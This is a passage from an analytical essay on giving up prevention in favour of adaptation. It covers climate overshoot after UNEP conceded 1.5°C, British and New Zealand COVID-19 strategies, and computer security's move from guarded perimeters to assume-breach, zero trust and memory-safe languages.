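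These two limits are connected, because reefs break waves before they reach the shore and shelter the fish that many islanders eat. As the coral dies, protecting the islands gets more expensive. Climate Analytics, a research group that advises vulnerable countries, also objects to treating such losses as a matter for adaptation. In its *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Rosanne Martyr argues that people whose land becomes uninhabitable or disappears are owed redress, separate from help with adapting.

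### Had prevention failed?

UNEP conceded in its September 2026 report that the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming. This was the first time it had called staying below that limit impossible rather than unlikely, according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*. *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says in report* (Borenstein, 2026) calls the change a "strategic retreat" and notes that UN officials kept insisting the goal was within reach long after experts had stopped believing it. UNEP now wants governments to prepare for decades above 1.5°C and then bring the temperature back down, a path known as overshoot.

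The report immediately revived the old fear of surrender. Bill Hare, who runs Climate Analytics, said it risked becoming "a call to apathy rather than a call to arms" because it mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres insisted that "overshoot is not surrender", in a message quoted in Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026).

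Whether prevention failed depends on what it was supposed to prevent. It failed to keep warming below 1.5°C or to reduce global emissions, which reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. But expected warming this century has fallen by more than 1°C since the Paris Agreement, though it is still far above the target. Tandon and Keating report that the policies in place when countries adopted the agreement would have led to just below 4°C. UNEP expects 2.8°C under the policies of 2026, and 2.6°C if countries carry out all their pledges.

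The size of the improvement is uncertain. The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives a starting point of 3–3.5°C, which would make the fall only 0.2–0.7°C. Just below 4°C is the better comparison because, like the 2.8°C, it refers to policies in force. Projections also change for reasons unrelated to emissions. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the fall in UNEP's estimate for current policies from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. UNEP's estimate was 2.6°C in September 2026 and 2.8°C in October. Differences of 0.1–0.2°C between reports therefore mean little, but a fall of a whole degree is hard to attribute to method alone.

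Emissions data also give some support to the view that prevention has had an effect. Emissions grew 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown 0.8% a year since 2016, according to UNEP's summary of its October 2026 report, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The slowdown came in the same years that adaptation gained official standing, so the talk of adaptation plainly did not stop prevention, though growth might have slowed more without it.

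### Policy or cheaper technology?

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering the projections. It also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from correcting forecasts that were too pessimistic.

Policy and technology helped each other, so the credit can't be divided neatly between them. German subsidies in the 2000s created a market for solar panels when they were still expensive, and Chinese manufacturers, with government support, learned to make them cheaply. Once the panels were cheap, people also bought them in countries with weak climate policies. Solar prices were already falling before the Paris agreement, so it doesn't deserve all the credit, and some belongs to governments that subsidised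 clean energy earlier.

After the US government reversed its climate policies, UNEP raised its projection of US emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes, Tandon and Keating report. This suggests that the policies had been making a real difference. But UNEP still expected US emissions to decline, only more slowly, so some of the decline no longer seems to depend on federal support. In China, UNEP expected emissions to peak in 2025 because renewable electricity was growing faster than demand for power. Industrial policy and low prices both contributed to that growth. A year later, UNEP thought it was too soon to say whether global emissions had peaked.

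UNEP's *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026) suggests that several clean technologies may be close to becoming mainstream, though it does not treat this as guaranteed. Someone who concluded in 2007 that emission cuts were futile would have been judging prevention by the cost of the technology available then, and that cost fell because people kept working on prevention.

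The loss of the 1.5°C goal is also weak evidence that the goal was infeasible from the start. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote UNEP's October 2026 report, blamed "decades postponing cuts to emissions" (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*). Like the weak programmes in Simpson's model of invasive species, half-hearted emission cuts reveal little about whether serious ones would have worked.

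### Why further cuts still matter above 1.5°C

Governments chose 1.5°C as a target, but nothing in the climate changes abruptly at that temperature. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist at the University of Victoria, told Borenstein that it was not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still means less damage. Partial prevention therefore has value, as it does with fraud.

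Each tenth of a degree may even matter more after the target is missed. Suppose that damage grows with the square of warming, a common simplification in economic models. Lowering the peak from 1.6°C to 1.5°C then avoids 0.31 units of damage, while lowering it from 2.8°C to 2.7°C avoids 0.55. The true relationship is uncertain, but if damage accelerates at all as warming increases, avoiding a tenth of a degree prevents more damage in a world heading for 2.8°C than in one close to its target.

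Tipping points complicate this, because the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets or the Amazon rainforest could pass a point after which their loss continues by itself. Further emissions cuts might then come too late to save that system. But there are several such systems, and nobody knows exactly where their thresholds are, so even after one is crossed, cuts would still reduce the risk of crossing others.

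There is still considerable room for prevention. In UNEP's lowest overshoot scenario, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This scenario requires countries to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their new pledges, if kept, would cut emissions by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates. Delay has made the task harder. The scenario requires cuts averaging 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, whereas cuts of 5.0% a year starting in 2019 could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit.

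Returning to 1.5°C would also mean removing carbon dioxide from the air, about 320 billion tonnes over the century in the same scenario. Planting trees could lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree at most, and scientists outside UNEP told Borenstein that the newer methods are unreliable and expensive. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to the peak. Tandon and Keating report that reversing 0.1°C would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes, or about five years' worth of emissions. Even then, extinct species would not return, and ice sheets would not regrow quickly.

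## What happened when governments decided a pandemic could not be stopped?

Unlike climate negotiators, British pandemic planners formally gave up on prevention. They did so in 2011, eight years before COVID-19 appeared, in the country's only national pandemic strategy.

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) states that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain or wipe out a new virus, either where it emerged or when it reached Britain. Officials expected local measures to have very limited success, warned planners not to rely on them to "buy time", and planned for the consequences instead. In their worst case, half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those would die. They asked local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

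The main tools were hygiene advice, a stockpile of antiviral drugs, hospital care and, eventually, a vaccine. Officials wrote that the government did not plan to close borders or stop mass gatherings "during any pandemic", in a passage that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published as evidence.

### Why this was reasonable for influenza

Influenza spreads quickly. People usually fall ill two or three days after catching it, which leaves little time to find and isolate their contacts. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the virus had already spread widely before international authorities heard of it. Britain also had antiviral drugs that worked against influenza, and manufacturers could probably produce a vaccine, though not until at least four to six months after scientists isolated a new strain. Swine flu was mild for most people who caught it, so closing schools for months would probably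 have done more harm than the virus.

Officials also had modelling that predicted cutting air travel to the UK by 90% would delay the peak by only one or two weeks, and cutting it by 99.9% might delay the epidemic by two months. The delays are short because infections grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an epidemic that starts with a tenth as many cases needs just over three extra doublings to catch up, which takes about ten days.

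But this reasoning assumes that the virus keeps growing inside the country. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is above 1, border controls only delay the epidemic. If domestic restrictions push R down to 0.8, each imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including itself, before the chain dies out. Then 100 infected arrivals a day lead to about 500 infections a day, while one arrival a day leads to about five. Border controls and domestic restrictions can therefore keep infections low together, even if neither can do so alone. The 2011 strategy assessed border closures, bans on gatherings and school closures one at a time, and found each of them ineffective or too costly.

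They objected partly because they worried that closed borders would interrupt supplies of food and medicine, and that closed schools would keep nurses at home with their children. These are good reasons not to restrict people's lives over a mild influenza, but they are much weaker when a virus might kill 300,000 people in four months.

### How an influenza plan carried over to COVID-19

The Department of Health thought its influenza plan would also work for other diseases, including SARS, a coronavirus that spread to about 30 countries in 2003. Health workers had stopped SARS by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked because patients mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill. COVID-19 was harder to stop because people could pass it on before they had symptoms, but its incubation period was about five days, so contact tracers had more time than with influenza. Britain's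 stockpiled antivirals did not work against COVID-19, and nobody in the country received a vaccine outside a trial until December 2020. Prevention therefore had a better chance of working against COVID-19 than against influenza, and adaptation would help less.

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, listed the strategy's failure to consider prevention adequately as the first of its four major flaws (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*). The strategy's worst case, applied to the population of 2020, meant up to 837,500 deaths. Hallett wrote that when officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage that many deaths, not that it could prevent them.

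Because planners took spread for granted, nobody prepared to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. The health service already did this for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases such as Ebola, but under a separate programme that pandemic planners did not draw on. Nobody worked out in advance what a lockdown would cost or when it might be justified. George Osborne, finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had not planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months. Ministers dropped the strategy within weeks of the virus arriving and improvised a lockdown, which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse called "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

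Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the doctrine behind the strategy was a bigger error than the focus on influenza. The evidence supports him, although he had an interest in blaming a document he had inherited, and he had been responsible for it for a year and a half without changing it. If planners had kept their focus on influenza but asked how to slow it without drugs or a vaccine, much of the answer would have applied to a coronavirus.

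The strategy did not produce good adaptation either. Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and that planners had paid too little attention to the economic and social effects of a pandemic. She judged that better preparation could have avoided some of the deaths and costs, but did not estimate how much difference it would have made.

### The week before the first lockdown

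In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that about 250,000 people in Great Britain would die even under the best attempt to slow the epidemic without stopping it. On 16 March, the UK government advised people to avoid social contact and told households where anyone had symptoms to stay at home. On 23 March, it ordered everyone to stay at home.

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers these decisions. Its best-known estimate is that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). That is 48% of the deaths in the first wave, according to *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025).

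Hallett found that if the government had brought in the milder restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* reports that she called February 2020 "a lost month". She also said that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two critics of lockdowns, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. The 23,000 figure came from Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, whose projections had helped persuade ministers to lock down. A writer for UnHerd (2025) complained that Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

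The critics are right that the figure of 23,000 comes from a model and can't be checked by observation, but it doesn't depend on extreme assumptions about growth. If infections doubled once in a week, and a lockdown has the same effect whenever it begins, starting it a week earlier roughly halves the deaths. Many estimates at the time had infections doubling faster than that. It is less certain that the legal order stopped the growth. If the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already brought R close to 1, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives.

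The estimate also stops at 1 July. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity, and some of them might have died in the second wave. These limitations cast more doubt on the precise number than on the conclusion that slowing the virus earlier would have saved lives, especially since anyone who avoided infection until early 2021 had a good chance of being vaccinated before catching the virus.

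### What elimination achieved

New Zealand's government tried to stop the virus, which British planners had ruled out. It closed the border to almost all non-residents on 19 March 2020 and began a strict national lockdown six days later, when the country had only a few hundred known cases. Returning citizens spent two weeks in guarded hotels. By June, health officials knew of no transmission in the community. For most of the next 14 months, people went to work, school and concerts much as before, except during short lockdowns when the virus got through the border.

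By the end of 2021, about 50 New Zealanders had died of COVID-19. Deaths from all causes were below the expected number in 2020 and slightly below it in 2021, partly because the measures against COVID-19 also kept out winter influenza. They rose above it in 2022, after the Omicron variant arrived. In *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025) estimate that there were 2,849 more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, an excess of 2.0%, with a plausible range of 705 to 4,712. This corrects their earlier estimate of 1,040, whose range included zero. New Zealand therefore probably had some excess deaths, but only about 55 per 100,000 people over the four years.

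Estimates like these depend on how many deaths the researchers expected without a pandemic. When New Zealand closed its border, immigration almost stopped and population growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.3%. Anyone who assumes the old growth rate continued will overestimate expected deaths by about 1,290 in 2022 alone, and so exaggerate how many lives the country saved.

Elimination does not seem to have just postponed deaths among frail people. Researchers at the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand found no substantive rebound in deaths from other causes after December 2021, according to the institute's *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures*. The opposite pattern, in which the pandemic kills people who would have died soon anyway and later deaths fall, seems to have been rare. A study of 34 countries up to 2024, described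 in the HKU School of Public Health's *e-Bulletin April 2026* (2026), found it only in Greece, Latvia and Poland.

Boyd and colleagues made the widest comparison, a study of 193 jurisdictions that they summarised for the Public Health Communication Centre at the University of Otago. They identified five that explicitly pursued elimination: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. In 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age, these five averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the other jurisdictions averaged 166.5 more.

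The difference is large, but five places are a small sample, and four of them are islands. Islands, whatever their strategy, had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000, against 194.3 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths only on islands, and that association weakened considerably once Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption. Honest and competent governments may have been better at every part of the response. Japan also had fewer deaths than expected in those two years, without an elimination strategy. The study ends in 2021, before any of the five had faced a large Omicron wave.

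A separate PHCC comparison partly addresses the island problem by comparing only the six rich island countries in the OECD. Of these, New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had the lowest excess mortality. But six countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, and several of the researchers behind both comparisons, including Michael Baker, had argued for elimination since 2020.

Even so, Britain might not have been able to eliminate the virus. Travellers had brought it into the country many hundreds of times by mid-March 2020, and lorry drivers crossed the Channel with food every day. Norway and Denmark are better comparisons for Britain than New Zealand is, because both have land borders and neither pursued elimination. Yet Scimex's *New Zealand had fewer deaths in 2020 than expected* reports that, of 29 rich countries, only New Zealand, Norway and Denmark had no excess deaths that year.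 This suggests that a government could hold the virus back for most of a year without closing its country off from the world.

### Sweden and the costs of restriction

Sweden is the best-known counterexample. Its government banned large gatherings and visits to care homes, but it kept schools open for younger children and relied mainly on advice. In 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. But over 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe, and some calculations put it below Norway's.

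This counts against the claim that long compulsory lockdowns were necessary to keep total deaths low, but it is weaker evidence that trying to slow the virus was pointless. Swedes changed their behaviour a great deal without legal orders, and many live alone and can afford to stay at home when they are ill. Much of Norway's excess deaths came in 2022, after it had reopened, and small changes in the estimate of expected deaths can reverse the ranking of the two countries. The Swedish government's own review commission concluded in 2022 that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in February and March 2020.

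Restrictions also did harm that death rates don't measure. In the first phase of its review, New Zealand's Royal Commission found that disrupted services had led to fewer childhood vaccinations, less cancer screening and longer waits for surgery, as The Spinoff reported. Strict infection controls isolated people in hospitals and care homes while they were sick or dying, which the commission called a "significant human cost", according to RNZ (2024). It also found that some vaccine requirements were too broad, lasted too long and damaged public trust, according to the NZ Herald. This loss of trust could make people less willing to cooperate in the next pandemic.

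The economic evidence is less clear. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border restrictions and economic growth in 2020 and 2021, so the common assumption that elimination ruins an economy has little support. But the data are noisy, so this result does not show that restrictions had no economic cost. Two years of growth figures also leave out the debt governments took on to pay wages, and they are a poor guide to how hotel owners fared in towns that depended on foreign tourists.

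### Leaving elimination

New Zealand's elimination strategy began to fail in August 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant reached Auckland. Only about a fifth of the population had received two vaccine doses by then. The city stayed in lockdown until December, by which time about nine in ten eligible people nationwide had been vaccinated. Omicron spread widely from early 2022, and the government moved to mitigation that February, according to PHCC.

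The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that elimination had saved many lives but was no longer feasible by this stage, and that the government had been slow to adapt to the new variants. The commission called the change of strategy "far from smooth", as quoted in RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). On 4 October 2021, the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, hinted at a change but did not clearly say what goal would replace elimination, according to The Spinoff. The Auckland lockdown ran six days longer than the head of the health ministry had recommended, according to 1News (2026). Officials were also slow to approve rapid tests, and laboratories could not keep up with demand in early 2022.

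This evidence supports the worry that people keep trying to prevent a threat for too long, but New Zealand's delay lasted weeks or months, and its main harm was lost freedom and income for Aucklanders. The commission estimates that COVID-19 has caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths since 2020. Nearly all of them came after the country had given up elimination, when most people at risk had been vaccinated. The figure is higher than the excess-mortality estimate partly because it covers more years and does not subtract the influenza deaths that the restrictions prevented.

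Hong Kong had been almost as successful. By the end of 2021, only 213 of its 7.4 million people had died of COVID-19. Vaccines had been available since February 2021, but by January 2022 fewer than a third of people over 80 had received two doses. Many older people feared side effects, some doctors advised frail patients to wait, and with so little virus around, vaccination did not seem urgent.

Omicron then got past Hong Kong's border controls, and the outbreak forced the government to abandon elimination before it had chosen to. Hospitals ran out of beds and treated patients outdoors in the cold. In March 2022 the city's death rate was among the highest recorded anywhere in the pandemic. About 9,000 people died within a few months, mostly older people who had not been fully vaccinated. That was about 120 deaths per 100,000 people, at least twice New Zealand's rate for the whole of 2022.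 Hong Kong's older population explains some of the difference, but the most obvious contrast between the two places is how many of their oldest people were vaccinated.

Mainland China had nine more months to learn from this. Its government kept eliminating outbreaks through 2022 with mass testing and city-wide lockdowns, including one in Shanghai that lasted two months. It abruptly ended most controls on 7 December 2022, after street protests and when outbreaks were already escaping control. Winter was beginning, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Most of the population caught the virus within about two months.

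Nobody knows how many people died. Chinese authorities reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks and later raised the total to about 83,000, but both counts left out people who died at home. Outside estimates mostly fall between one and two million. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December 2022 and January 2023, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. They had to extrapolate from obituaries at three universities, whose staff and retirees may not resemble the rest of the country.

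The central estimate of 1.87 million deaths means China lost about 130 people per 100,000, close to Hong Kong's rate. Over a million Americans died of COVID-19, or more than 300 per 100,000. If the central estimate is roughly right, China's long period of prevention still saved many lives, even with such a badly prepared exit. If deaths were at the top of the estimated range, China's advantage over the United States would largely disappear.

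### How governments used the time

Elimination ended in all three places, so its benefit depended on what people did before then. This matches the case in the earlier arithmetic where prevention is sure to fail eventually but delays the harm while people build defences. AI researchers hope for a similar period, which they call an adaptation buffer.

More time did not mean better preparation. Mainland China had almost two years between the start of mass vaccination and its reopening, while Hong Kong had less than a year. New Zealand had about ten months and did best, because it vaccinated most of the people who were most likely to die. Even there, vaccination was slow until Delta arrived, and Aucklanders spent months in lockdown while the rest of the country caught up on vaccination. Successful prevention seems to have made people less motivated to prepare for its failure.

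The comparison is limited because the three populations used different vaccines and had different hospitals, and China's death toll is too uncertain for a close ranking. But it is well established that vaccination greatly reduced the risk of dying from Omicron, so the link between low vaccination among older people and deaths does not depend on this comparison.

New Zealand's elimination strategy also benefited from luck. When the country closed its border, nobody knew whether a vaccine would work, and scientists had never produced one for a new disease within a year. Without vaccines or good treatments, the government would have had to choose between staying closed indefinitely and accepting many of the deaths it had postponed. Elimination would then have achieved much less for the same hardship.

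The British strategy of 2011 looks weakest on whether a country could delay an epidemic. British planners expected an influenza vaccine to take at least four to six months, and the modelling they cited suggested that extreme travel restrictions might delay an epidemic by two months, at most half of the wait. They had good reasons to think such restrictions were not worth imposing for most influenzas, but that doesn't mean delay was impossible. They were right that no government would contain the virus worldwide, but wrong to infer that a country could do little to delay it at home.

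New Zealand's commission wants future governments to present elimination as temporary from the start, because the strategy is hard to leave. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, lists the commission's other recommendations, which include a legal duty to review the strategy regularly and report to parliament, or an independent board to do so. A review in mid-2021 could have examined how many older people were still unvaccinated and what would end the restrictions. Baker and colleagues also want the country to be able to close its border quickly if a new disease passes a set severity threshold, so that officials do not have to work out how after the virus has arrived.

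## Why did computer security begin to assume that attackers get in?

Network defenders gradually came to expect intruders over about 15 years, whereas British pandemic planners gave up on containment in a single document. Most defenders kept their firewalls, and software makers later found they could prevent one of the largest groups of security flaws after all.

### The guarded perimeter

The early internet served a small academic community whose members mostly trusted each other. That trust faded in the late 1980s, after incidents such as the Morris worm, a self-copying program that slowed the internet in November 1988. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how organisations then put firewalls, devices that filter traffic, between their own networks and the internet. They largely trusted every person and machine inside the firewall. Security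 staff compared the ideal network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre.

Spencer and Pizio add that the perimeter's advocates were less naive than later critics suggested. An American report from the period already recommended dividing large systems into smaller parts and severely restricting how the parts interact. But many companies protected only the perimeter.

A boundary is useful only if the people and data that matter stay behind it. Employees began to work from home and hotels, and companies gave suppliers and customers direct access to their systems. Each new connection needed another opening in the firewall.

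Attackers with a valid password could also get past a firewall. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the main American credit bureaus. He had the passwords of the bureaus' clients, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up kept downloading reports until 2002. The bureaus never noticed the fraud, and it was found by one of their customers, Ford's lending arm, after it checked its bills. The US government estimated that the thieves took about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million. A stronger firewall would not have stopped them, because the requests looked like ordinary business.

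Attackers also got in through flaws in software. When a maker learns of a flaw, it issues a patch, but customers may take weeks to install it. Kutscher (2026), of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers in 2025 began using flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed. Some of the attackers he describes get in through the perimeter equipment itself, deliberately targeting routers and the gateways that let staff connect from home.

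### From stronger walls to expecting intruders

In the late 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began to study "survivable" networks. They defined survivability as a system's ability to fulfil its mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents. For example, a survivable hospital network might lose its billing system and still deliver test results to doctors. The researchers were interested in large networks with no central control and no single boundary to guard.

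Companies also took up the idea for commercial reasons. Security chiefs at several large corporations founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against reliance on the network perimeter. One of them, Simmonds (2004), argued that a hardened perimeter was unsustainable and at odds with business needs. The companies wanted to trade and cooperate over the internet, and firewalls got in the way. They were giving up a form of prevention partly because it lost them business, not only because it failed.

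In 2007 the Jericho Forum called the loss of the perimeter "inevitable" and set out principles for security without it. Individual systems and data would need their own defenses, although firewalls could still provide basic protection. The group closed in 2013, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared its mission accomplished in the announcement.

Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had meanwhile proposed a replacement called zero trust. A zero-trust network treats every request as hostile until it has checked it, even if it comes from the same office. Kindervag's three rules were to secure access to every resource wherever the user is, to give people only the access their job requires, and to inspect and log all traffic. Much of this is still prevention, applied at every resource instead of only at the network's edge. The logging and the limits on what any one account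 can reach help once an attacker has got in.

Michael Hayden, a retired general who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, put the assumption more bluntly in 2012 when he said, "If somebody wants to get in, they're getting in." O'Reilly's *Assume breach* treats this remark as the core of the approach. The assumption is most plausible for determined attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Many criminals will move on to an easier target, so ordinary precautions still keep a lot of them out.

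In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework that divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last three matter mainly when protection has failed. In 2021 the US government ordered its agencies to plan a move to zero trust.

Most organisations kept prevention and added the new model to it. Parnes (2023) calls breaches inevitable in *A Mindset Shift for Cloud Security Resilience*, written for a company that sells help in responding to them. He would still spend half of a security budget on prevention, 30% on detection and 20% on response. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a larger change, from seeking perfect prevention to designing systems that absorb attacks and recover. It argues that absolute security is "neither achievable nor economically sustainable",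 which is hard to dispute, but imperfect prevention can still be worth paying for.

### One intrusion under two designs

Suppose an attacker calls the help desk of a manufacturer with 2,000 computers, pretends to be a sales manager who has lost her phone, and persuades the staff to reset her password. According to Kutscher, 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with deceptive calls, while the share that began with phishing emails had fallen to 6%.

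| What the attacker does | Guarded perimeter | Assume breach |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in as the manager | The network trusts the account from then on | The network also checks the device, and may refuse an unknown laptop |
| Looks for other machines | All 2,000 are within reach | Segmentation splits the network into 50 parts with guarded crossings, so about 40 are within reach |
| Tries to gain more powers | The manager's account can install software and open most shared files | Least privilege limits the account to sales files, and administrators get extra powers only for the length of a task |
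| Copies files for several weeks | Nobody records traffic inside the network | Logging produces an alert when a sales account requests engineering drawings |
| Encrypts the machines and demands a ransom | The attacker has already deleted the backups, which used the same passwords | One copy is out of reach, and staff have practised restoring from it |

These measures limit what the attacker gains from one success and give the company several more chances to notice the attack, though they don't make the help desk better at spotting a liar.

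Each measure can also fail. Logs, for example, help only if they go back far enough. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions lasting 393 days on average, in which attackers used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that let them return whenever they liked. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many do, would have no record of the first ten months of such an intrusion. It could not tell how the attackers got in or what they took, and might have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

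In 2025, ransomware gangs systematically destroyed backups and the systems that check logins, so that victims had to either pay or rebuild. If the backups accept the same administrator's password as everything else, an attacker who steals it defeats both prevention and adaptation. In the earlier arithmetic, doing both was poor value when they failed together like this. Mandiant advises companies to keep copies that nobody can alter, put them under separate logins and regularly test whether they can restore from them.

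### Do defenders find intruders sooner?

The longest-running data is on dwell time, the time attackers spend inside a network before anyone discovers them. Mandiant publishes the median for its own investigations every year. It fell from 416 days in 2011 to 24 days in 2020, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. It reached a low of 10 days in 2023, according to Vumetric's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024), then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

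These figures cover only the cases that one firm investigated, and the mix of cases changes from year to year. Ransomware makes the trend look better than it is, because a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. A rise in ransomware therefore shortens the median even if defenders are no better at finding intruders. In 2025, 44% of the ransomware victims first learned of the break-in from the attackers.

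The share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves is a better measure of skill. It rose from 31% in 2014, according to eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), to 52% in 2025. Monitoring therefore probably improved, though these figures also come from one firm's cases.

The stealthiest intruders still stay for months. Median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. Mandiant thinks these cases explain most of the recent rise in dwell time.

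Fast attackers have become faster, so finding them after two weeks is often too late. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another gang. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in.

Total losses from internet crime are almost useless for judging whether assuming breach has worked. Americans reported $1.4 billion in losses to the FBI in 2017 and $16.6 billion in 2024, but most of that came from investment scams and other frauds, which have little to do with how a company arranges its network. The FBI's ransomware figures also leave out lost business.

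### Slow recovery, and who could not afford the new model

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its own systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyber attack. It made no cars for about five weeks, began a phased restart on 8 October and returned to normal production only in mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of such events, put the damage to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion and the number of organisations affected at more than 5,000. Many were small suppliers that had no orders to fill, though they had not been attacked themselves. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to help keep the supply chain going.

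JLR has published little about its network's layout, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards were missing. But most of the cost came from the weeks of lost production. A company able to isolate one factory, or rebuild its ordering system in days, would have lost far less to the same intruder.

If a multinational recovers this slowly, smaller organisations can expect to do worse. The Jericho Forum's founders worked for large corporations with specialist staff. Keeping one person watching for alerts all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. A small firm, a school district or a rural hospital may have one or two people for all of its computing. Hospitals also own scanners and other machines that cannot run modern monitoring software. In 2011 the analyst Wendy Nather used the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which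 an organisation cannot protect itself.

Some customers also had to pay extra to find out that someone had attacked them. In 2023, Chinese hackers read US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed because it paid for a premium service with more detailed logs. After public criticism, Microsoft made more of its logs available at no extra charge.

### Preventing the flaws themselves

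While their customers adapted to intruders, some software makers returned to prevention, starting with memory safety. A program written in C or C++, the languages behind most operating systems, can read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. For example, a program might set aside space for a name of 16 characters, and an attacker might send 200. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to the name, and a skilled attacker can choose them to make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. Memory-safety mistakes typically account for about 70% of the serious flaws in large C and C++ products.

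For decades, software makers mostly patched these flaws after discovery, made them harder to exploit, and built tools to search for them. Google (2024) argues that these measures didn't address the underlying cause and placed a growing burden on developers and users. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these flaws by automatically checking the program before or while it runs.

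Google's Android team began to prioritise these languages for new code in about 2019. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Their share fell to 24% by 2024 and to less than 20% in 2025, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

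The team achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Engineers gradually find and fix flaws in old code, so most of the remaining flaws are in new or recently changed code. Google models this as exponential decay. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, the share left after t years is e^(−t/2.5), which halves about every 1.7 years and falls to 14% after five. Once programmers stop adding flaws, the total falls quickly even if most of the code is still in C and C++. Google also worked to make its older code safer in the same years, so the new languages may not be the only cause of the improvement.

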